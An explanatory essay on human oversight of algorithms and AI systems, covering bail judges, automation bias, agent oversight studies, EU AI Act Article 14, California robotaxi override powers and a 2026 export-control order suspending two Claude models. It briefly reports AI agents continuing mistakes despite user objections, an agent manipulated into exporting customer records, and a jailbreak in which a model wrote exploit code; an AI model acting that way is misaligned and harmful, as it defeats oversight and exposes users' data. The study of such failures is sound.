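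The remaining 10% of judges improved on the algorithm. They overrode it no less often than the other judges did, and for defendants who were similar on the facts the algorithm uses. The difference seems to come from how they used other information. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the others gave more to demographic factors such as race. The others also put too much weight on an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they became more likely to detain low-risk defendants, with no detectable reduction in misconduct.

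In the terms of the off-switch game, most of these judges had an error rate above the threshold and a few had one below it. A court would like to let only those few overrule the algorithm, but it would struggle to identify them. Angelova and colleagues warn that most of their estimates for individual judges are too imprecise for that. Experience, politics and legal training did not predict which judges were good at overruling the algorithm, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

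A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, suggests the opposite. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses 1,891 cases in which chance determined whether the judge saw a risk assessment. Seeing it made the judge about 5.6 percentage points more likely to agree with its recommendation, but did not make the decisions measurably more accurate. The paper also estimates that the recommendations alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly because following them would have meant cash bail for more people who would not have been arrested again. The data are interim, and the paper presents them as an illustration of its method, not as the trial's final results.

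The two findings can be reconciled because the studies tested different things. The bail study in the mid-Atlantic city compared judge and algorithm at the same release rate, so it tested which was better at ranking defendants by risk. The Dane County analysis evaluated the algorithm's recommendations as given, including a cutoff harsher than the judge's. An algorithm can rank people well but set the cutoff in the wrong place. This suggests having people set the cutoff and mostly leave the ranking to the algorithm, although the two studies also involved different tools and neither tested that arrangement.

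Judges also have their own reasons for following or rejecting advice. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30–40%. Albright interprets this to mean that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. Presumably it is easier to defend releasing someone who goes on to commit a crime if the official tool recommended release.

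Public pressure doesn't seem to make the overrides better. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants, but misconduct rates barely changed. The judges went back to normal soon after the vote.

### Over-reliance on automated advice

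The bail judges mostly erred by trusting themselves too much. The opposite and better-known problem is automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and to discount evidence against them. Its main effect is that people fail to override the system when they should.

The worked example shows what this does to the value of asking. Let *b* be the share of good actions that the person blocks and *m* the share of bad actions that they let through. Waiting is then worth 7(1 − *b*) − 6*m*, and it beats acting without asking when

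6(1 − *m*) > 7*b*.

A reviewer who approves everything has *b* = 0 and *m* = 1, so waiting is worth 1, the same as having no reviewer. This reviewer doesn't make the outcome of the game worse, but an organisation that relies on them has no protection and may not know it. A reviewer who catches a fifth of the bad actions is worth having only if they block fewer than about 17% of the good ones.

How common automation bias is depends a good deal on whom researchers study. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked annotations labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct an error if doing so took extra effort, or if they already thought well of AI. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not.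 Five of the nine had recruited paid online workers for tasks they had no knowledge of or stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker or absent among experts doing something close to their real job.

The survey's explanation is that many participants had no incentive to review the advice properly. This is probably right but only partly reassuring, because much real oversight resembles the online task more than the expert one. Someone who approves several hundred outputs a day to meet a target has expertise but little reason to use it on any single item.

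### Overseeing AI agents

A risk score is a single number, whereas the person who oversees an AI agent has to follow a long series of actions, any of which might matter. There is still little evidence on how people manage this. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use software agents, criticises most research on oversight for being either conceptual or reliant on artificial checking tasks.

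*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studies how people oversee a working AI agent. An initial study of how 12 people use AI day to day found that their oversight often lapsed without their being aware of it. In a second study, 36 participants completed programming tasks with an AI coding agent. Each participant encountered correct output, output that visibly failed and output with a hidden flaw, while the researchers recorded their gaze, physiological signals, interactions and results. The hidden flaw matters most for safety, because no error message alerts the overseer to it. Since people can lapse without noticing, telling them to pay attention may not be enough to fix oversight.

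*Looks Fine to Me* deals with people who fail to object. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of incidents, includes many cases where someone objected and it made no difference. In 25 of 42 failed interventions involving less autonomous systems, the agent received the user's objection but continued or escalated its mistake. Carey makes a similar point about off switches. Typing "stop" into a chat gives the model more text to process, which it may or may not act on, whereas a button that ends the process from outside does not depend on the model's response.

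In other incidents in the collection, nobody had time to object. Someone used a request worded as routine administration to get a financial firm's reconciliation agent to export 45,000 customer records. The agent did not need anyone's approval, and the system logged the export only after the data had left. In another case, an agent from the software-building service Lovable wrote a login check that blocked authorised users and admitted unauthorised ones. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records. Because the collection leaves out successes, it can't show how often oversight works. It does show that a nominal overseer can fail for quite different reasons, and that closer attention would have prevented only some of these failures.

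The obvious remedy for the data export is to require approval before any large transfer. But approval steps multiply, and if an agent asks before touching every file, the person will soon start agreeing by reflex and *m* will drift towards 1. Asking only about actions that are hard to reverse reduces the number of questions. This fits the file-deletion example, where the best policy was to ask about the code that might crash the computer but not about the code that would fail harmlessly.

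### Oversight as reassurance

Many laws and policies treat a person with the power to overrule an algorithm as the main safeguard. Ben Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined such rules and argued that legislators had never properly tested the assumption that people can do this job. If they can't, the policy gives no protection. It can even shield a bad algorithm from criticism, because the agency can reply that a human makes the final decision. Green would require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that it suits the task and that the proposed oversight works.

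Green had experimental grounds for doubt. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts a 2019 study in which he and Yiling Chen gave participants pretrial case files, some with a risk score and some without. The score did not make participants' decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity.

Newer evidence supports Green's worry about reassurance. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 participants rated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants considered algorithms' decisions less fair than human judges' decisions. The gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say, even if the review was minimal. Among Black liberals, it only narrowed. So a court could win back most of the public's trust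 with a reviewer who hardly looks at the file, though this doesn't mean that courts will do so.

The strongest reply to Green is that a minority of bail judges beat the algorithm. Removing human discretion from that court would have improved the average decision but lost the best ones. Another reason to keep people involved, which accuracy studies do not capture, is that the algorithm's designers may have given it the wrong objective. If a judge refuses to use a tool at all because it measures the wrong thing, a count of good and bad overrides would miss that. Neither point justifies a rule that only requires a human to be present.

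### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider may build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to put in place. Other parts of the Act cover general-purpose models as such and give the European Commission powers of its own.

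The article lists what the overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or "disregard, override or reverse" its output
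- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

These powers differ in reach. Disregarding an output affects one decision and can happen before any harm. Reversing an output happens afterwards, and can undo the rejection of a loan application but not a leak of customer records. The stop power halts the whole system, and the requirement that it halt in a safe state matches the goal in ISO/IEC's specification.

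For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to verify each identification separately before anyone acts on it, with an exception for some uses in policing, migration and border control. The second reviewer helps only to the extent that the two reviewers' mistakes are independent. If each would miss 20% of false matches, together they would miss 4% if their errors were unrelated, and the full 20% if the same resemblances fooled both. Two people who trust the same software are likely to share some errors, which would raise their combined miss rate above 4%.

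Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed the duties for high-risk systems (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Until then, providers may follow Article 14 voluntarily, but regulators cannot enforce it.

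The explicit warning about over-reliance improves on the older rules that Green criticised, since the drafters evidently knew that people defer to machines. But awareness of a bias is a weak defence against it, and weaker still if people don't notice their own lapses. The article also doesn't warn about wrongful overrides. An employer could comply by letting every recruiter reject the software's ranking without restriction, and end up with the equivalent of the bail court.

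Much therefore depends on the deployer. Another provision of the Act requires it to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests training overseers on cases where the system is known to be wrong, showing them its confidence and limits at the moment of decision, and ensuring that overruling it does not harm their careers when they have throughput targets to meet. An employer could check the last of these quite easily by looking at whether the staff who override most often also have the worst performance reviews.

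The Act gives the power to override to the overseer, not to the person whose application the software rejected. That person has to look elsewhere, such as Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, which allows people to contest certain important decisions made solely by automated means and to demand human intervention in them. An organisation can argue that a decision signed by a human was not solely automated. A careless reviewer can therefore leave the applicant worse off than no reviewer would, because the applicant may lose the right to demand human scrutiny without having received any.

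## Narrow powers over robotaxis in California

A fire crew blocked by a driverless taxi needs the car moved at once. California has therefore given limited powers over robotaxis to emergency dispatchers, police officers, firefighters and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Each can intervene in a few specified ways, and most of the powers come with a deadline for the company to respond. This is probably the most developed example of delegated power over an AI system, though much of it depends on the robotaxi companies' own staff.

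### Remote assistance

California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, adopted in April 2026, distinguishes remote drivers from remote assistants. A remote driver steers, brakes, accelerates or changes gear in real time. A remote assistant gives the car information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot handle, and can set it a new goal, but does not drive it. For example, an assistant might tell a car that the lane ahead is closed and to go around the cones. The car's software still controls the speed and steering angle and monitors for pedestrians.

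Waymo's robotaxis work mainly in the second way. A team of "fleet response" agents answers the driving software's questions, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Waymo says the software treats an answer as one more piece of information and can reject it.

Delay is one reason for leaving the driving to the car. A car at 30 mph covers about 13 m in a second, so a remote driver whose video arrives half a second late sees the road from nearly 7 m behind the car's current position. The DMV therefore requires more of remote drivers than of remote assistants. Drivers need a permit from the department and a good driving record, while assistants need a valid driving licence and the company's training and certification.

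Assistants still have some overrides. They must be able to immobilise a car, and to bring it to a controlled stop and keep it there with the automated driving switched off. But they mostly answer questions, as the person does in the off-switch game. Waiting has no penalty in that game, but a robotaxi may be in the middle of a junction while it waits.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco. At one point 130,000 customers had no electricity, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic lights went dark across much of the city, and Waymo's cars began stopping in the road.

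The cars were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the software sometimes requested confirmation from an agent. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in these requests created a backlog, which delayed the answers and added to the congestion.

SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, gives a harsher account in its summary of a March 2026 public hearing. It says over 1,500 robotaxis stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes. This figure probably counts some cars more than once, because Waymo had only about 1,000 cars in the Bay Area at the time. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

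A simple model shows how a fleet can seize up like this. Suppose a company runs 1,000 cars and has 20 agents on duty, each of whom needs half a minute per request, so that together they answer 40 requests a minute. On an ordinary day each car asks for help once an hour. That comes to about 17 requests a minute, and hardly any car has to wait. During a power cut, each car asks after every ten minutes of driving. If all the cars were moving they would send 100 requests a minute, so a queue builds up. It stops growing only when so many cars are stuck in it that the rest send no more than 40 requests a minute:

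cars moving = answers per minute × minutes of driving between requests = 40 × 10 = 400.

The other 600 cars are stopped, and each waits 600 / 40 = 15 minutes for a response. Doubling the number of agents would get 800 cars moving. Software that requested help half as often would do the same for much less money, but the cars would then make more decisions that nobody had checked.

At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose the ratio of remote staff to cars, how long its cars had obstructed traffic, or when it would have more capacity. It said it had adjusted the driving software, trained its hotline staff further and begun to sort problems by priority.

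Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a failure of the software in the cars. That seems right but incomplete, because somebody also designed software that could send so many requests at once. The way the agents worked may have made things worse. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out in an analysis that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first, which is hard to do if every request is treated as a separate problem.

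The power cut also exposed a weakness in what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, which the DMV defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A robotaxi stopped in front of a fire engine can meet this definition and may be safe for its passengers, but it is unsafe for the rest of the city.

An earthquake could be much worse than the power cut. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the power cut knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic lights, and suggests that hundreds of frozen cars could block the roads in a disaster. The DMV requires driverless cars to have a backup communications network, and companies must describe what their cars can do if the link fails. If the backup network fails too, nobody can override the car remotely.

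### What emergency officials can order

California had already addressed some of these problems with AB 1777, which Assemblymember Phil Ting wrote in 2024. The law gives police and emergency officials several powers over driverless cars. The DMV implemented these powers through its new rules, and the emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*.

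The main new power is the emergency geofencing message, an instruction to a company to keep its cars out of an area. Dispatchers, firefighters, medical crews and police officers can send one by any common means of communication and can identify the area by an address, a junction or coordinates. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The restriction lasts as long as the official specifies.

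The two-minute deadline covers only the company's instruction to its cars, although Fox 11 Los Angeles' *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* reports that the company must get a car to detour or leave within that time. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that commenters thought the department's draft went further than AB 1777, and that the department changed the definition to match the law. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) adds that cars already inside the area must leave and that the company may lose part or all of its permit for a violation. It sets no deadline for the last car to leave.

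There is no well-documented use of the geofencing power yet, so the power cut is the best guide to how it might perform. A message would probably have kept moving cars away from the burning substation. It would have done less about cars that had already stalled, because a car waiting for an agent's answer may be unable to drive away until that agent responds. Officials also have to prepare in advance, because a company has 30 business days, or about six weeks, to supply the necessary information after an official tells it that they wish to start sending messages. A city that first contacts the company on the day of an earthquake may not get that information in time.

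A company must certify that responders can reach staff who know the car's situation within 30 seconds, both on a dedicated emergency line and through a voice device at the car. Those staff must be able to immobilise the car, move it as the responder directs or let the responder move it. A 30-second answer would be a great improvement on the power cut, when one response from Waymo took almost an hour. However, the rules set no minimum number of staff. A company only has to describe how it decides how many remote assistants to have available, and one that plans for an ordinary day will presumably miss the 30-second target in a major emergency.

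A manual override would let responders act without waiting for anyone. The DMV's announcement lists access to such overrides among the new requirements, but the deployment rules require it only if a car has an override system. In that case, the system must allow police and firefighters to immobilise or move the car, and the company must train them to use it. If a car has no such system, the company still controls the intervention, and responders have to ask it to act.

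Police can also issue a notice of noncompliance when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it urgent because the car's behaviour seemed dangerous. The notice doesn't stop the car, and AB 1777 sets no fine for a company that receives many. Assemblymember Ting's office (2024) said the notices were meant to give the DMV more information for adjusting permits after repeated problems.

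### Restricting or suspending a permit

The DMV's own power is much broader than geofencing, because no company may run driverless cars on California's roads without its permit. The new rules let the department restrict that permit by reducing the number of cars, the area or the hours of operation, or by requiring a person on board. Before these changes become binding, a company normally gets 30 days' notice and can ask for a hearing.

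The department can act at once in some cases, such as an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury if operations continue until an investigation is complete. The company can request a hearing within five days, and the department must hold it within 21 days of the request, but the cars stay off the road in the meantime. The hearing officer is the DMV's director or someone the director appoints from the department's staff, so the company first contests the order before the body that issued it.

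| Who intervenes | What they can do | How fast | How the company can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency official | Order cars out of an area | Company must instruct its fleet within 2 minutes | No appeal in the deployment rules |
| Responder at the scene | Have remote staff stop or move a car | Staff must answer within 30 seconds | No appeal in the deployment rules |
| Police officer or firefighter | Use a manual override, if the car has one | At once | No appeal in the deployment rules |
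| Police officer | Issue a notice of noncompliance | Company must report it within 72 hours, or 24 if urgent | No hearing on the notice itself |
| DMV | Restrict, suspend or revoke a permit | After 30 days' notice | Hearing before the order takes effect |
| DMV, on stated grounds such as an imminent hazard | The same | At once | Hearing within 21 days of a request, with the order in force |

The fastest powers are the hardest to contest, which is reasonable while they stay small. If a dispatcher closes four blocks to robotaxis for an hour without good cause, a few passengers have to walk further. But the powers could come to be used more broadly, because the definition of an emergency covers sudden threats to property and public services as well as to life, a very large number of people can send a geofencing message, and the rules set no maximum duration. The lack of an appeal would matter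 much more if a city began to close whole districts for days.

### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

The most important test of the permit power came before these rules. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car over, as it was designed to do after one. The woman was under the car, which dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

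The human driver was mostly at fault for the first collision, and perhaps no software could have avoided it entirely. Cruise was at fault for the dragging, which resulted from a manoeuvre meant to make the car safe. How well such a fallback works depends on how accurately the system has detected what happened. The new requirement that remote staff be able to stop a car and keep it stopped would suit such a case, but staff would have had only seconds to act.

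Cruise's staff met regulators the next day. The DMV later said that the video it saw at the meeting ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise replied that it had shown the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that the staff had intended to rely on the full video to inform officials, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing it properly. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging to them, although many of its employees, including senior managers, already knew about it.

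The DMV obtained the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise paused driverless operations nationwide two days later. In November it recalled 950 cars to change how they responded after a collision. For about three weeks after the crash, Cruise's other driverless cars had kept driving around San Francisco with the same flaw, and the officials who could stop them did not at first know about it.

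This was a missed override, in large part because of the missing report. The DMV had the legal authority to suspend the permit from the first day, but a video that ended at the first stop showed only a robotaxi braking for someone a human driver had knocked down, which is weak grounds for a suspension. Bad reporting can't explain the whole delay, though, because the DMV took 11 more days to act after it had the full video.

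The penalties that followed were mostly for what Cruise had told officials. In 2024 the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxis to carry paying passengers, fined Cruise $112,500 for withholding information. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, imposed a $1.5 million penalty because Cruise's crash reports had left out the dragging. Cruise also admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine in exchange for a deferred prosecution. These penalties totalled about $2.1 million. Losing the permit, and the public trust that went with it, was surely the heavier punishment, since General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by the time it stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

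Under the present rules, misrepresenting safety information is still a ground for immediate suspension. The DMV can also suspend a company after notice for including misleading data in any submission or failing to answer the department's questions in time. These rules make concealment riskier for a company, but officials can use them only after they discover it. The DMV discovered Cruise's omission because another agency happened to know about it. The reporting duties for general-purpose AI have the same weakness, and there may be no bystanders to witness what a company leaves out.

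### The federal crash-reporting order

Cruise filed its incomplete reports to NHTSA under the agency's Standing General Order, in force since 2021. The order requires companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system, or a driver-assistance system such as Tesla's Autopilot, was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. NHTSA uses the reports to find individual crashes that need investigating and kinds of crash that keep happening.

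An amendment that took effect in June 2025 gave companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. It also set a $1,000 property-damage threshold for reporting minor crashes of driverless cars, and dropped the requirement to report a driver-assistance crash merely because a vehicle needed towing. The longer deadline may not make the reports much worse, since a company knows more after five days than after one. The delay would matter if a whole fleet had a dangerous flaw and regulators relied on the report to learn about it.

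California has protected itself against further cuts to federal crash reporting. Its rules require companies to send the DMV their full federal crash reports, and if NHTSA rescinds the reporting order, the June 2025 version will still apply to crashes in the state. The DMV can also send a company a "preliminary information notice" without waiting five days if it receives a credible report from the public or another agency, and it can demand a faster answer if it suspects an imminent hazard.

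The federal data alone cannot support comparisons between companies, though people often use it that way. Under the order, companies report crashes but not the miles their cars drove. A company with four crashes in 100,000 miles has four times the crash rate of one with ten crashes in a million miles, but the data would show only that it had fewer crashes. Companies also differ in how much they learn about their own crashes. A manufacturer whose cars transmit data automatically will hear about many crashes that another would discover only through a complaint, which can make its record look worse. Several companies may report the same crash, and a company can ask NHTSA to withhold parts of its account as confidential business information.

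California's rules fill part of the gap by requiring quarterly reports of miles driven. The DMV has also stopped collecting "disengagements", a count of every time the automated system switched off during testing, because the count included precautionary and routine interventions and was a poor measure of safety. This was a sensible change, because test drivers should take over when in doubt, and a company that expects people to judge it by its disengagements has a reason to discourage them from doing so.

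A stalled car that hits nothing does not appear in the crash data, so the federal order would have missed most of what went wrong in the power cut. California now also requires quarterly reports of "vehicle immobilisations". But the DMV's definition refers to manual intervention, so a car that waits 15 minutes for an agent's answer and then drives off by itself may not count. If such cars are excluded, the reports could show 63 incidents for the power cut instead of more than 1,500.

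## The June 2026 order that took two Claude models offline

In June 2026, federal officials decided that two of Anthropic's models were a security risk and ordered the company to stop foreigners from using them. Anthropic could not tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it cut off everyone. The officials used export controls, the rules that keep sensitive technology away from foreign rivals, because American companies need no permit to offer a chatbot. Driverless cars do need a permit in California, which is why the state's DMV could take Cruise's robotaxis off the road.

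### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. On the same day it offered Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. The US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. A person close to the company said the government had also approved the release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

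Researchers at Amazon then found a way around the safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke by phone to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. The Decoder adds that executives from other technology companies reportedly joined him in warning the administration. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it stood to lose if the models went offline.

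Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official describes hours of failed attempts to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic says the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein recounts the version given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, who says that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that Anthropic refused. These accounts could all be true. But a new classifier presumably takes longer than 90 minutes to train and test, so by Friday afternoon a demand to fix or withdraw the model was in practice a demand to withdraw it.

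The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the order and about nine hours after the call. By comparison, the DMV took 11 days to suspend Cruise after it had the full video.

### What the order required

The order was a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The requirement applied until further notice, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations.

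Export law defines a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation incorporated abroad. It also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, known as a "deemed export". The order therefore covered a French student in Boston, a bank in Paris and Anthropic's own foreign staff.

Anthropic suspended the models for everyone, although the order did not bar Americans from using them. The company explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Checking passports when people open accounts would have solved only part of the problem. The law firm Greenberg Traurig points out in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that foreigners can also reach a model indirectly,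 through a customer's internal tools, coding software or automated agents. Anthropic would therefore also have had to know the nationality of its customers' employees.

| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | Glasswing partners |
| 12 June, under the order | US citizens, permanent residents and US organisations, and others with a licence | The same, among Glasswing partners |
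| 12 June, in practice | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | About 100 approved US organisations |
| 1 July | The public | Approved US organisations, with talks on wider access |

The government ordered a restriction on who could use the models, but the result was a shutdown. More notice might have allowed a narrower response. Two weeks later, the department and Anthropic agreed on a list of organisations that could use Mythos 5 again, and a similar list on 12 June would have let at least those organisations keep their access.

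The order worked at all because Anthropic hosts the models. No order could have recalled copies of an open-weight model.

### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the shutdown. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to a list of named organisations, to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's own, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. He kept the right to change the list at any time. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) puts the number of organisations at around 100. For several days, some foreigners could therefore use Mythos 5 while the American public still had no access to Fable 5, which has more safeguards. The department had approved the Mythos 5 organisations by name, but nobody had vetted Fable 5's users.

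Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 worldwide the next day. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which other Glasswing partners, American and foreign, could have Mythos 5, so the government's influence over access evidently outlasted the licence requirement.

The law firm Spencer Fane examined the letter of 30 June in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Lutnick based his decision on three commitments by Anthropic:

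- to detect and address security risks proactively
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for its current and future releases
- to inform the government of malicious activity

The department may bring the licence requirement back "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The detailed terms of the commitments are not public. A change of circumstances could mean almost anything, so Anthropic cannot know in advance what would trigger another order. Anthropic must also report malicious activity to the department, which has the advantage over an office with no powers that it can act on the reports. The drawback is that Anthropic must report bad news to the same department that can take its models offline again.

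In its own announcement, Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for joint research. It trained a new classifier to block the technique that Amazon had reported, and says this works in over 99% of cases. The classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so the episode continued to affect users after the models returned.

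### How serious the risk was

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. The letter contained no evidence for this. Officials told Anthropic about the bypass only orally, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which called the order a misunderstanding.

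Anthropic mainly argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company and asking the government to lift the restrictions. Sacks, however, said that the bypass made a cyberweapon operable.

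The rule for deciding when to override a system, which compares the probability of danger (*p*) with the losses from a missed override (*M*) and an unnecessary one (*W*), helps to show where the two sides disagreed. It assumes that a justified override prevents all of the harm. Now suppose that attackers who lose Fable 5 can still do a share *s* of the damage with other models. The override then prevents only (1 − *s*)*M*, and acting is better when

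*p* > *W* / (*W* + (1 − *s*)*M*).

When *M* is 99 times *W*, the original threshold is 1%. It rises to about 9% if the attackers could do 90% of the damage with other models. If they could do all of it with other models, no probability is high enough.

Anthropic was in effect arguing that *s* was close to 1. That argument is convincing for the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, though it relies on Anthropic's own tests. It is less convincing if officials feared that someone who had got past the safeguards once would get further next time. Mythos 5 was far better than Opus 4.8 at writing working exploits, so *s* would be low for an attacker with full access to its abilities. Anthropic itself expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour.

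Even so, nobody had found one by the end of June. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. On the public evidence, the override looks wrongful. The government may have had secret evidence that would change that conclusion, but it has publicly claimed little more than that it assessed the risk itself.

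### What the shutdown cost

The interruption was probably smaller than it sounds from Anthropic's description of Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Fable 5 was three days old, so few businesses could have come to depend on it, and Opus 4.8 and the other Claude models stayed online. The most exposed customers were those whose software switches to the newest model automatically, a risk that Greenberg Traurig raises.

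Neither Anthropic nor the government has published an estimate of customers' losses or Anthropic's lost revenue. Customers who lost money had little hope of recovering it. Mondaq notes that Anthropic's standard terms let it suspend a service that the law prohibits and exclude liability for the consequences. Spencer Fane adds that an 18-day interruption falls into a gap in many contracts between short outages that earn the customer a credit and long ones that allow the customer to terminate.

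The interruption of security work may have mattered more. Glasswing partners, who used Mythos 5 to defend computer systems, lost it for two weeks or longer. Nobody has published a count of the flaws that went unfixed, and making one would be hard without knowing what the defenders would have found. The order also barred Anthropic's foreign researchers from the models. Rozenshtein warned that this could exclude some of the people needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

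Axios reported that the loss stunted allies' cyber capabilities, but it did not name or quote any allied government. In Mondaq's article, lawyers in Britain treat the episode as a threat to national security and point out that hosting a model there would not help, because the American company could still shut it down remotely.

The effect on investors is equally uncertain. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing earlier that month, soon after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. Kahn (2026) suggested in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the order could make investors less enthusiastic.

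### The legal basis

The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies a company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. It has sent these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the tool familiar but the breadth of this order unprecedented. Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known case of the US using export controls on a particular frontier model.

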